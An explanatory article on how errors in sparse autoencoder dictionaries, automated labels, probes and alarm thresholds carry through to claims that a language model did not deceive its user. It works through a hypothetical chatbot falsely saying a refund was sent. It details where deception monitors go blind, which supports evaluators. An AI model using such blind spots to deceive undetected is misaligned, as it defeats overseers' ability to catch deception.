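# How errors in interpretability tools carry through to AI monitoring and safety conclusions

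## The tools between a model's activations and a safety claim

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, this means examining the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Safety is one of the main reasons to do this, because a model's written answer can mislead, and an evaluator who sees only the answer may be unable to tell. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists deceiving users and deliberately underperforming on tests among the behaviours that input-output testing may miss.

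A model's activations are numbers that nobody can read directly, so researchers use a chain of tools to get from them to a claim such as "this model did not deceive its user". A learned dictionary breaks the activations into units, a language model writes a label for each unit, a classifier or threshold turns scores into alarms, and steering experiments test whether a unit affects the model's behaviour. Each tool treats the previous tool's output as correct, so an early mistake can carry through to the safety claim. AI developers already rely on parts of this chain. Google runs activation-based misuse detectors in Gemini, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's pre-release report on that model, includes a section on investigations of the model's internals.

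### From text to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Most of the tools described here read the residual stream, the running sum that the model passes from layer to layer. Anthropic describes a model's internal state as a long list of numbers without a clear meaning, in which each concept spreads over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. An evaluator therefore can't look up "deception" at a fixed position in the vector.

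Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a late refund, and the chatbot replies that it sent the money yesterday. To find out whether the model deceived the customer, an evaluator runs the conversation through the model and saves one layer's activations for the tokens of the reply. The choice of layer matters because, according to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, complex concepts like intentional deception often mature in the middle-to-late layers. We call one of the saved activations x.

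### The dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few pieces from a large stock. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, z:

z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The SAE learns the two matrices W and the two offsets b during training. Each entry of z shows how strongly one unit, called a latent, is active. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes to the rebuilt activation. Together, the latents and their directions are called the dictionary. Many papers call a latent a "feature", but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two terms, because a learned direction may differ from the concept it is supposed to match. The paper describes a large suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its open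 Gemma 3 models.

The function σ keeps most of z at zero. In Gemma Scope 2 it leaves an entry unchanged when the entry exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is λ times the number of non-zero entries in z. Older SAEs, described in *SAEBench*'s comparison of designs (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), penalize the total size of the entries instead of their number. Neither version specifies which concepts the SAE should learn.

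A toy example shows the effect of a sparsity penalty of λ per active latent. Suppose the activation is x = (3.1, 4.0) and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reconstruct x exactly with the first two latents, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also use only the third latent, at strength 5.06, which gives x̂ = (3.036, 4.048), a squared error of 0.0064 and a penalty of λ. For any λ above 0.0064, the single latent gives a lower total loss, so training pushes the SAE towards it. The evaluator then gets a simpler but slightly less accurate description of the activation.

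Real dictionaries are far larger. Those in Gemma Scope 2 range from about 16,000 latents to a million, with targets of 10 to 150 active latents per token. Several cover the same layer, so the evaluator has to choose one. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a dictionary of 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active, for most people looking for behavioural traits. Every such dictionary loses some of the information in the activations, and another dictionary may divide the same activations differently.

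Researchers give an SAE more latents than the activation has numbers because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once. The SAE takes in activations and puts out a short list of active latents. This method relies on the assumptions that the model stores concepts as directions that add up, and that sparse directions are the meaningful ones.

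### Labels

Latents have only numbers after training, and a dictionary can hold a million of them, so researchers have automated the labeling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran their SAEs over a sample of 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then showed a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description to use as the label. One latent was active on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and the language model described it as tracking words of movement or change that often signal a return or a reversal. Labeling a million latents this way costs about $200.

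Researchers then grade the label by giving it to a language model with a mixed set of texts and asking the model to pick out the texts on which the latent is active. If the model picks well, the label predicts the latent's activity on those texts. McDougall and colleagues used a similar check for Gemma Scope 2.

The labelling stage turns a record of where a latent was active into an English phrase. It assumes that the latent tracks one describable thing and that the sampled texts show what it is. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to treat such descriptions as hypotheses until separate tests support them. In the refund case, suppose one latent is strongly active on the words "sent the money yesterday" and is labelled "false assurances to a customer". The label gives the evaluator a lead, but the word "false" comes from a language model that was given a few dozen snippets, none from this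 conversation.

### Three routes to an alarm

A monitor computes a score from a model's live or recorded activity and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Evaluators can get the score in three ways, which depend on the dictionary to different degrees.

**Labelled latents.** The evaluator searches the labels for words such as "deception" or "false assurances", picks the latents that match, and raises an alarm when one of them exceeds a threshold. She doesn't need a collection of known lies to find these latents. Researchers also select latents this way for other purposes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which studies models that turn broadly harmful after training on narrow harmful data, ranked the latents, sorted the top 200 by hand according to their written explanations, and used that sorting to choose around 30 per model for steering.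 A latent with a misleading explanation would have been unlikely to be selected, whatever it did in the model.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's internals, such as its SAE latents. To detect deception, it needs example replies already marked as honest or deceptive. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe. Researchers run the model on every example and pass the last token's activation through the SAE. They then keep the latents whose average strength differs most between the two sets, 16 or 128 of them in most of the paper's tests. Finally, they train a logistic regression on those latents, which gives each one a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The method uses the SAE's dictionary of latents but not the labels that describe them, though an analyst may read those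 labels afterwards to explain what the probe picked up.

Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built a working monitor of this type that classifies the topic of a conversation. It reads 150 latents at each of ten layers and assigns one of seven business topics to every token. They trained it on finished texts and then ran it unchanged while the model was generating text. They could do this because the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, whether the model is processing existing text or generating it.

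**Probes on activations.** The classifier can also take x as input directly, without an SAE. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such probes for detecting requests that seek help with cyberattacks. The simplest one multiplies each token's activation by a learned vector of weights, averages the results over the prompt, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can run a countermeasure. The probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

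| What the alarm depends on | Labelled latents | Probe on latents | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Written labels | Yes | Only to explain the probe | No |
| Marked examples for training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar divide across the field. Some researchers take a network apart and then ask what each part does. Others start from a concept and look for the part of the network that matches it. Probes take the second approach, so they can find only what their makers thought to define. Using a probe also assumes that the labeled examples are correct and resemble the conversations it is later used on.

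### How to grade a monitor

To see how well a monitor works, evaluators run it on cases whose answer they know. Say the evaluator has nine chatbot replies, four deceptive and five harmless, and her monitor gives them these scores:

- deceptive: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3
- harmless: 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1

She sets the threshold at 0.5. The monitor flags three of the four deceptive replies, so its recall, the share of real cases it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless replies, a false positive rate of 20%. If she raises the threshold to 0.75, the false alarm disappears and recall falls to 50%. Some papers, including Kramár and colleagues', report the false negative rate, which is 100% minus recall.

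AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen real case (here, a deceptive reply) scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The four deceptive and five harmless replies form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The deceptive replies at 0.9 and 0.8 each scored higher than all five harmless ones, the reply at 0.6 scored higher than four, and the reply at 0.3 scored higher than three. The deceptive reply therefore scored higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on where the evaluator puts her threshold, so she cannot tell from it alone how many lies she will catch or how many false alarms she will have to read.

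That depends on the threshold, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) treats choosing it as a separate problem. The operator sets a limit on false alarms, then looks for the threshold that catches the most real cases within that limit. This requires enough harmless cases. If 5% of harmless cases score above a threshold, the chance that 59 independent harmless cases all score below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With fewer than 59, the operator cannot be 95% confident that any threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%.

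She must also decide whether to count each reply or each conversation as one case. If a monitor has a false positive rate of 5% per reply and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of ten replies is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A safety claim about "the user" usually concerns the whole conversation.

### Steering

A monitor detects a correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal influence on the output. Researchers test for causal influence by changing the activations. In the simplest form of steering, they take a latent's direction d, choose a strength α, and replace the activations x with x + α·d while the model runs. A negative α weakens the direction. They then compare the model's text with and without the change.

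In the refund case, the evaluator could strengthen the "false assurances" latent while the chatbot answers a new customer. If the chatbot starts to promise payments that it has not made, that would support the label, but she should also check what else changes. Karvonen and colleagues include a test of this kind in their benchmark. They move selected latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan. They also check whether the model still gives French as the language of Paris, since a clean intervention should change only the country.

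In steering, an evaluator pushes a model's activations along a direction and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The evaluator chooses the direction based on its label or a probe's weights, and assumes that it is the right one to push.

### The written conclusion

In the last stage, an evaluator writes the safety claim. Suppose the monitor raised no alarm during the refund conversation, and she writes, "This model did not deceive its user." If she used labelled latents, she assumes that the layer she read carries information about deception and that the dictionary has latents for the kind of deception at issue. She also assumes that the language model that labelled those latents described them in words her search would find, and that her threshold is low enough to catch this sort of lie. Her only evidence about the threshold comes from test cases, which may not resemble a conversation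 about refunds. If she also cites a steering experiment, she assumes that its result on one set of prompts holds on another.

A probe on raw activations replaces the dictionary and the labels in this list with examples that someone marked as honest or deceptive, and with that person's idea of deception.

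## How errors combine along the chain

The dictionary, the labels and the threshold behind a safety claim can each be wrong. Some errors vary from one transcript to the next and tend to average out. Others affect every transcript in the same way, so collecting more transcripts doesn't reduce them. We can use basic probability to work out how far each kind can shift the final claim.

### Learned tools as measuring instruments

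The link between a latent and a concept comes out of training, so nobody designs it knowing why it works, as the maker of a mercury thermometer does. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, calls a trained model used as a measuring instrument a learned measurement function, and shows that two such models can be equally accurate while measuring differently. She trained two linear models to infer air temperature from different, partly overlapping sets of sensors, and tested both on data from a later period. They were about equally good in terms of error, accuracy of confidence intervals, and robustness to added noise. But the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature, which testing only one of the models would not have revealed.

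Žliobaitė takes such a disagreement to mean that the measurement itself is not well defined, not that one model is right and the other wrong. In her view, interpretability findings are meaningful only to the extent that the measurements behind them are stable. She accepts that an unstable model can still predict or rank well. A monitor that only sorts transcripts for human review may therefore work well enough even if it is unstable, but a claim that a latent measures deception requires stability.

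### Reliability and validity

An instrument is reliable if it gives the same answer each time, and valid if it measures the right thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. In the refund case, if the language model labels one latent "false assurances" on the first run and "payment updates" on the second, the error is random, and the evaluator can discover it by running the labelling a few more times. If the latent is instead active on every promise about money, true or false, the error is systematic. Each repetition then gives her the same misleading reading and makes her more confident in it.

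The same problem comes up when researchers extract data from scientific papers. According to *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), correct values from other sources can outnumber a single mistyped one. But if many papers contain the same misreading of a unit, the wrong values can become the majority, and no purely statistical check can then distinguish them from the correct ones.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that one test used to compare SAEs gives repeatable but misleading scores. The test removes the latents most closely tied to a class, such as a profession, and checks whether this damages the classifier for that class more than the others. Across five runs of the 500-latent version on the same SAE, the scores varied by only 2.8% of their average. But the score fell as SAEs were trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better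 than a trained one. Scores on the test of written labels varied even less, by 0.5% of their average. Chanin could not check that test's validity on synthetic data, where the correct latents are known, because those latents don't stand for anything a label could describe.

Random error lowers the correlations that an evaluator can observe:

r_observed = r_true · √(rel_x · rel_y)

Here x might be a latent's score for each reply and y a human rating of how deceptive the reply is. The reliabilities rel_x and rel_y run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no random error, and r_true is the correlation that error-free measurements would show. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the example of a measure with a reliability of 0.40. Even if r_true is 1 and the other measure has no random error, the observed correlation cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. If the human ratings have a reliability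 of 0.70, the maximum drops to √(0.40 × 0.70), or about 0.53. An observed correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from an excellent latent with noisy scores or a mediocre one with precise scores, and an evaluator needs the reliabilities to tell which.

The formula assumes the errors in x and y are independent. If a language model writes a label and a similar model grades it, both may make the same mistake, and their agreement will then make the label look more accurate than it is. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can distort later results even when accuracy and agreement are high.

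### A monitor that raises no alarm

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An evaluator runs a monitor on 1,000 transcripts, based on one latent labelled "false assurances". The monitor raises no alarms, and she wants to know how common false assurances could still be.

By the rule of three, if something never happens in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If there are no alarms in 1,000 independent transcripts, this puts the alarm rate below about 0.3%.

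The behaviour can be more common than the alarms, because the monitor misses some cases. Suppose the right latent fires on 80% of real cases and the threshold keeps 90% of those. Recall is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the limit on the behaviour's rate is:

0.3% / 0.72 ≈ 0.42%

This assumes that she picked the right latent. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the dictionary contains one and, if it does, a 0.7 probability that she found it from its label. The probability that she picked the right latent is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which leaves a 37% chance that the monitor can't detect the behaviour. In that case it would have raised no alarm however often the model deceived people, so she would learn nothing from the 1,000 transcripts.

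### Why the four numbers do not make one recall

The dictionary either contains the latent for all 1,000 transcripts or lacks it for all of them, and the same goes for the evaluator's choice of label. It is therefore wrong to multiply all four numbers, get a recall of 0.454, and report that the behaviour's rate is below 0.3% / 0.454, or about 0.66%. That calculation assumes that the dictionary and the label could fail on one transcript and work on the next.

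To see how much this matters, suppose the model deceives people in 1% of conversations. With a single recall of 0.454, the chance of getting no alarms would be (1 − 0.01 × 0.454)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The correct calculation keeps the blind and the working monitor apart:

0.37 + 0.63 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.72)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

| Transcripts | Chance of no alarms, one recall of 0.454 | Chance of no alarms, shared errors kept apart |
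|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0% | 37% |

Running a monitor on more transcripts can rule out the possibility that it missed deception by chance, but not that it is unable to detect it. The evaluator would do better to run the monitor on known cases of deception. If it flags them far more often than harmless transcripts, it can detect that kind of deception.

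Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when they want to declare a region free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain the usual method in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. The authorities choose a low "design prevalence", a level the disease would reach or exceed if it were present, and calculate the chance that every test would be negative at that level. The 1% above serves as the design prevalence for deception.

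Suppose the monitor raises no false alarms, and the evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that the model deceives people in 1% of conversations or never does. Seeing no alarms should then lower her probability that the model deceives people from 50% to 0.37 / (1 + 0.37), or 27%. If she had used the single recall of 0.454, she would have arrived at about 1% and probably concluded that the model doesn't deceive people.

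Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the general argument about estimates of catastrophic risk. An estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the overall probability of an event X is:

P(X) = P(X | sound) · P(sound) + P(X | flawed) · P(flawed)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability rises to just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. A second, independent argument would reduce the flaw's contribution.

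Some errors that look specific to each transcript can also be shared. The 80% figure in the example is an average over many kinds of deception, so it can hide absorption, where a more specific latent activates in place of the general one in some cases. If the model tells only one kind of lie in the 1,000 transcripts and that kind is absorbed, the monitor will miss every lie. The recall of 0.72 applies only if the transcripts contain roughly the same mix of cases as the test set.

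Shared errors also limit what a second monitor can add. In engineering, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) warns that even a small chance of a common cause disabling two protective barriers can dominate the chance that both fail. Suppose two evaluators search the labels of the same dictionary independently, and each has a 0.3 chance of missing a suitable latent. The chance that both end up with a blind monitor is:

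0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.18

More than half of this comes from the 0.1 chance that the dictionary has no such latent. Having more people search the labels can't bring the result below 0.1. Getting below that would require a monitor that doesn't depend on this dictionary.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much assuming independence can change the estimated risk. When ten safeguards each have a 0.1 probability of failing, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they all fail for the same reason.

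Correlated errors can also help when a chain needs every step to work. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one fails in 9.75% of runs and both fail in 0.25%. With the positive correlation in the example, the figures are 8.33% and 1.67%. The correlation slightly lowers the chain's failure rate, but it would make two redundant monitors fail together almost seven times as often.

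### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

When the monitor does raise alarms, the evaluator needs to know how many of them are real. In another illustrative example, 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain deception. With a recall of 0.72 the monitor flags 72 of them. With a false positive rate of 1% it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless transcripts. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is:

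72 / (72 + 999) ≈ 6.7%

A small labelling mistake could raise the false positive rate to 2%, which would reduce precision to about 3.5%. For example, the "false assurances" latent might also be active on certain honest promises, adding one percentage point to the rate. That increase would be hard to notice in a test of a few hundred transcripts, but it would nearly double the number of alarms people have to read for each real case.

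Better recall wouldn't raise precision much. A monitor that caught all 100 cases at a false positive rate of 1% would still have a precision of only 9.1%. At the original recall, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 42%. A claim that a rare behaviour is present therefore depends mostly on specificity, the share of harmless cases the monitor doesn't flag, while a claim that it is absent depends on recall. The dictionary and the label affect both specificity and recall, so an evaluator has to check them for the errors that matter to her claim.

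*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect in detectors that check an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has redirected it. These detectors don't read activations, but the same arithmetic applies to ones that do. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each real one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult ones. In the eleven published evaluations that the paper reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, so precision figures from those tests are a poor guide to precision where attacks are rare.

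Precision can be much better if specificity is very high. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions through. With one attack per thousand interactions, its precision is 47.4%. The paper also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Whether 47.4% is good enough depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Many false alarms may be acceptable if each one only prompts a phone call before a large transfer, but may not be if each one blocks a routine call.

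An evaluator may want to know how common the behaviour is without reading every alarm. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models that grade text, corrects the alarm rate for the monitor's errors:

real rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, an alarm rate of 1.071%, specificity of 99% and recall of 72% give the correct rate of 0.1%. With the same alarm rate and recall, a specificity of 99.1% would imply a real rate of 0.24%, and for 98.9% the formula gives a negative number. She would have to know the specificity to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and measuring it that precisely requires a very large set of harmless transcripts.

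*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for rare cases involving pregnancy, faces the same limit. According to the paper, when cases occur at a rate of about one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is close to perfect. The study first narrowed the reports to a group in which about 78% were real cases, and applied the correction only to that group.

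### How later stages change an error

The stages after an error determine how much damage it does. When a behaviour is rare, a small loss of specificity causes a large loss of precision, as in the example above. If the dictionary lacks the right latent, the error carries through the label search, the threshold and the written conclusion, because none of these stages can supply the missing information.

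A later stage can also discard correct information. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, with a language model that judges its conversations and a gate that decides whether each test conversation passes. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. The main problem was that nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate, which responded only to technical failures and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction breaks down when the alarm rate is zero, because there is no signal left to correct.

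Other stages correct earlier errors. Kramár and colleagues describe a design for Gemini in which a second classifier examines cases whose probe score falls between two thresholds. Suppose a similar check in the example removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones. About 65 real alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so precision would rise from 6.7% to about 56%. Recall would fall from 0.72 to 0.65, and the check would not catch the 28 cases that never triggered an alarm.

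Early mistakes can account for only a modest share of the final error, so their contribution needs to be measured. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, traced errors through its own multi-step process for judging review comments. In one branch of the process, the error rate at the final step was 31.41% when the earlier steps were clean and 47.45% when they were imperfect. But the cases with imperfect earlier steps accounted for only 15.73% of the final errors by word count. Improving the early steps would therefore have helped less than one might expect from the difference in error rates.

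The evidence supports more caution for SAE latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested whether latents that correlate with a concept are also causally connected to it. In one realistic configuration, it classed 77% of the matched latents as candidates for acting on noise. It recommends using latents only to send cases for closer review, and never taking an automatic action because a latent is active or inactive. Closer review can catch false alarms, but transcripts that raise no alarm need a separate check, such as having people read a random sample.

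## What a dictionary fails to reconstruct

In the example of a monitor that raised no alarms, the 10% chance that the dictionary lacked a suitable latent was a guess. To improve on it, an evaluator will probably look at the scores that developers publish with a dictionary. Two common scores measure how well the dictionary rebuilds activations. Both are averages over ordinary text, so a dictionary can score well and still lose a concept that rarely comes up.

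### Two scores for a reconstruction

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the total variation in the activations:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

E is the average over many tokens. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that x̂ is no closer to x than the average activation is. Because the formula squares the errors, large and frequent variations dominate the score.

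The other score measures how much the model's next-token loss rises when researchers replace x with x̂. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 0.80.

The two scores can rank SAEs differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that learn only the part of an activation that a linear formula does not predict. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones, but preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

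### Losing a concept that appears in 1% of inputs

Neither score depends much on a rare concept. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of inputs, where it shifts the activation by 2 units along one direction. Other activity adds noise along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the total variance of the activations is 400, the concept contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 2² ≈ 0.04, or about 0.01% of the total.

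A monitor that reads this direction in the original activations works very well. If the noise follows a normal distribution, its AUROC is:

Φ(shift / (noise × √2)) = Φ(2 / 0.71) ≈ 0.998

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that the reconstruction keeps a tenth of the shift and all of the noise.

| | Original activation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Shift when the concept is present | 2 | 0.2 |
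| Noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.61 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 95% | 3% |

The monitor is now almost useless, but the missing 1.8 units add only 0.01 × 1.8² ≈ 0.03 to the mean squared error. A dictionary that would otherwise explain 80% of the variance now explains 79.99%.

The damage depends on the noise staying the same, which it may well do, because other latents with overlapping directions are active for unrelated reasons. If the reconstruction instead shrank the shift and the noise by the same factor, the AUROC would still be 0.998, and the evaluator would only need to lower her threshold.

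The next-token loss can also fail to show that a concept is missing. If losing the concept raises the loss by 0.3 on the 1% of inputs where it is present, the average rises by only 0.003. The loss might not rise at all. In the refund case, the chatbot's next words may be the same whether or not it sent the money, so the model would predict them just as well from a reconstruction without that information.

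A concept's share of the variance grows with the square of its shift but only in proportion to its frequency. A concept that appears in 1 of every 10,000 inputs would need a shift of 20 units to account for as much variance as the concept in the example.

### When one direction dominates the variance

In some models, a few tokens have extremely large values in a few dimensions, and most of the variance then lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs rebuild this direction almost exactly, which pushes explained variance close to 1 however badly they rebuild everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then:

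unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

Their SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance. Outside the dominant direction, 33% of the variance was unexplained.

The ratio between the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction and the unexplained share of total variance differs widely among published dictionaries. For Gemma Scope 2, it was typically 2.1. At that ratio, a dictionary that misses 10% of the total variance misses 21% of the variance outside the dominant direction, which is more likely to matter to an evaluator. For the original Gemma Scope, the ratio was close to 1. For another suite, Qwen Scope, it was almost 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan left out the extreme activations, which Qwen Scope's developers also exclude from training.

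Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error outside that direction by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. Most of the error therefore has some other cause.

### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error x − x̂, the difference between an activation x and its SAE reconstruction x̂. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, used 150,000 of them to fit a linear formula that predicts the error from x, and tested the formula on the rest. It explained about half of the variation in the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A linear formula that predicted only the size of the error usually explained 70% to 95% of the variation in size. Neither formula would work if SAEs made their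 mistakes at random. Engels et al. concluded that SAEs mostly fail to learn whole groups of directions.

The nonlinear error is the part that the formula could not predict. At the middle layers of Gemma 2, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. The predictable part shrank, so it probably contains the concepts that a larger dictionary would add. The nonlinear part seems harder to break into latents. An SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and at some other layers the nonlinear error shrank somewhat in larger dictionaries.

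Larger dictionaries also tended to make large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so an evaluator whose dictionary reconstructs a suspicious passage poorly can't assume that a larger one will do much better.

The model uses what the dictionary misses. Engels and colleagues added either the predictable or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the model again. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. This doesn't prove that the nonlinear part contains concepts, since adding it back may help just by making the activation more like those the later layers normally receive. They also cite Wes Gurnee's earlier finding that SAE errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same size do. This gap disappeared in follow-up studies that compared SAE errors with steps in the direction from one real activation to another.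 An SAE error may therefore do about as much harm as moving the activation partway towards that of some unrelated text.

### Which concepts can stay in the error

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out what a dictionary that minimises its training loss can leave out. A pattern can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each latent is off. A strict sub-concept doesn't meet this condition. If labradors appear only when the "dog" latent is active, the SAE can lower its loss by mixing the "labrador" direction into the "dog" latent, because this changes nothing on inputs without dogs.

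In the refund case, suppose false assurances about money occur only when a "payments" latent is active. An ideal dictionary wouldn't leave them in the reconstruction error, but it might mix them into the payments latent, where a monitor would have trouble telling them from honest statements. Deception that occurs across many topics could stay in the error.

Once the error on every activation has a length no greater than the sparsity penalty λ, adding another latent no longer lowers the loss. A concept with a weak enough effect could therefore remain unlearned no matter how many latents the dictionary has.

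Dorrell derived these results for an older type of SAE with a perfect encoder. They are necessary conditions, so they can rule out a pattern in the error but can't show that one will appear. He also tested them on dictionaries trained on web text for GPT-2, a small model. When he applied those dictionaries to computer code, he found errors that violated the conditions, which suggests that training on code would have captured more of its structure. A dictionary trained on web pages may have similar gaps when an evaluator uses it on chatbot conversations.

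A concept can be lost even when the reconstruction is perfect. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three concepts at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The model stores them in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions, so the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These rebuild the activation exactly, but the second concept, which is the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

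In this example the model has already merged the two concepts, so no tool that reads only this activation could separate them. Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover the true concepts if they are so sparse that two are almost never active together. Rarity helps because a rare concept seldom coincides with its opposite, though rarity is a disadvantage during training.

### A test with 3,200 known concepts

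Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from concepts they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the concepts and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. The most common concepts appeared in about 1 of every 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 of every 300,000.

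They trained four types of SAE on these activations. Each had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, the correct numbers for this data. The types differ mainly in how they choose the active latents. TopK keeps the same number for every activation, while BatchTopK sets the limit across a batch, so the number can vary between activations. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, as in Gemma Scope 2, and Matryoshka arranges its latents in a hierarchy. The researchers then compared each true direction with the closest one in the dictionary.

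All four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent.

The differences in concept frequency explain how an SAE can have both a high score and a low recovery rate. In this data, the most common 8% of concepts account for a little over half of the variance. The rarest half account for less than 1%, so an SAE could miss all 1,600 of them and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

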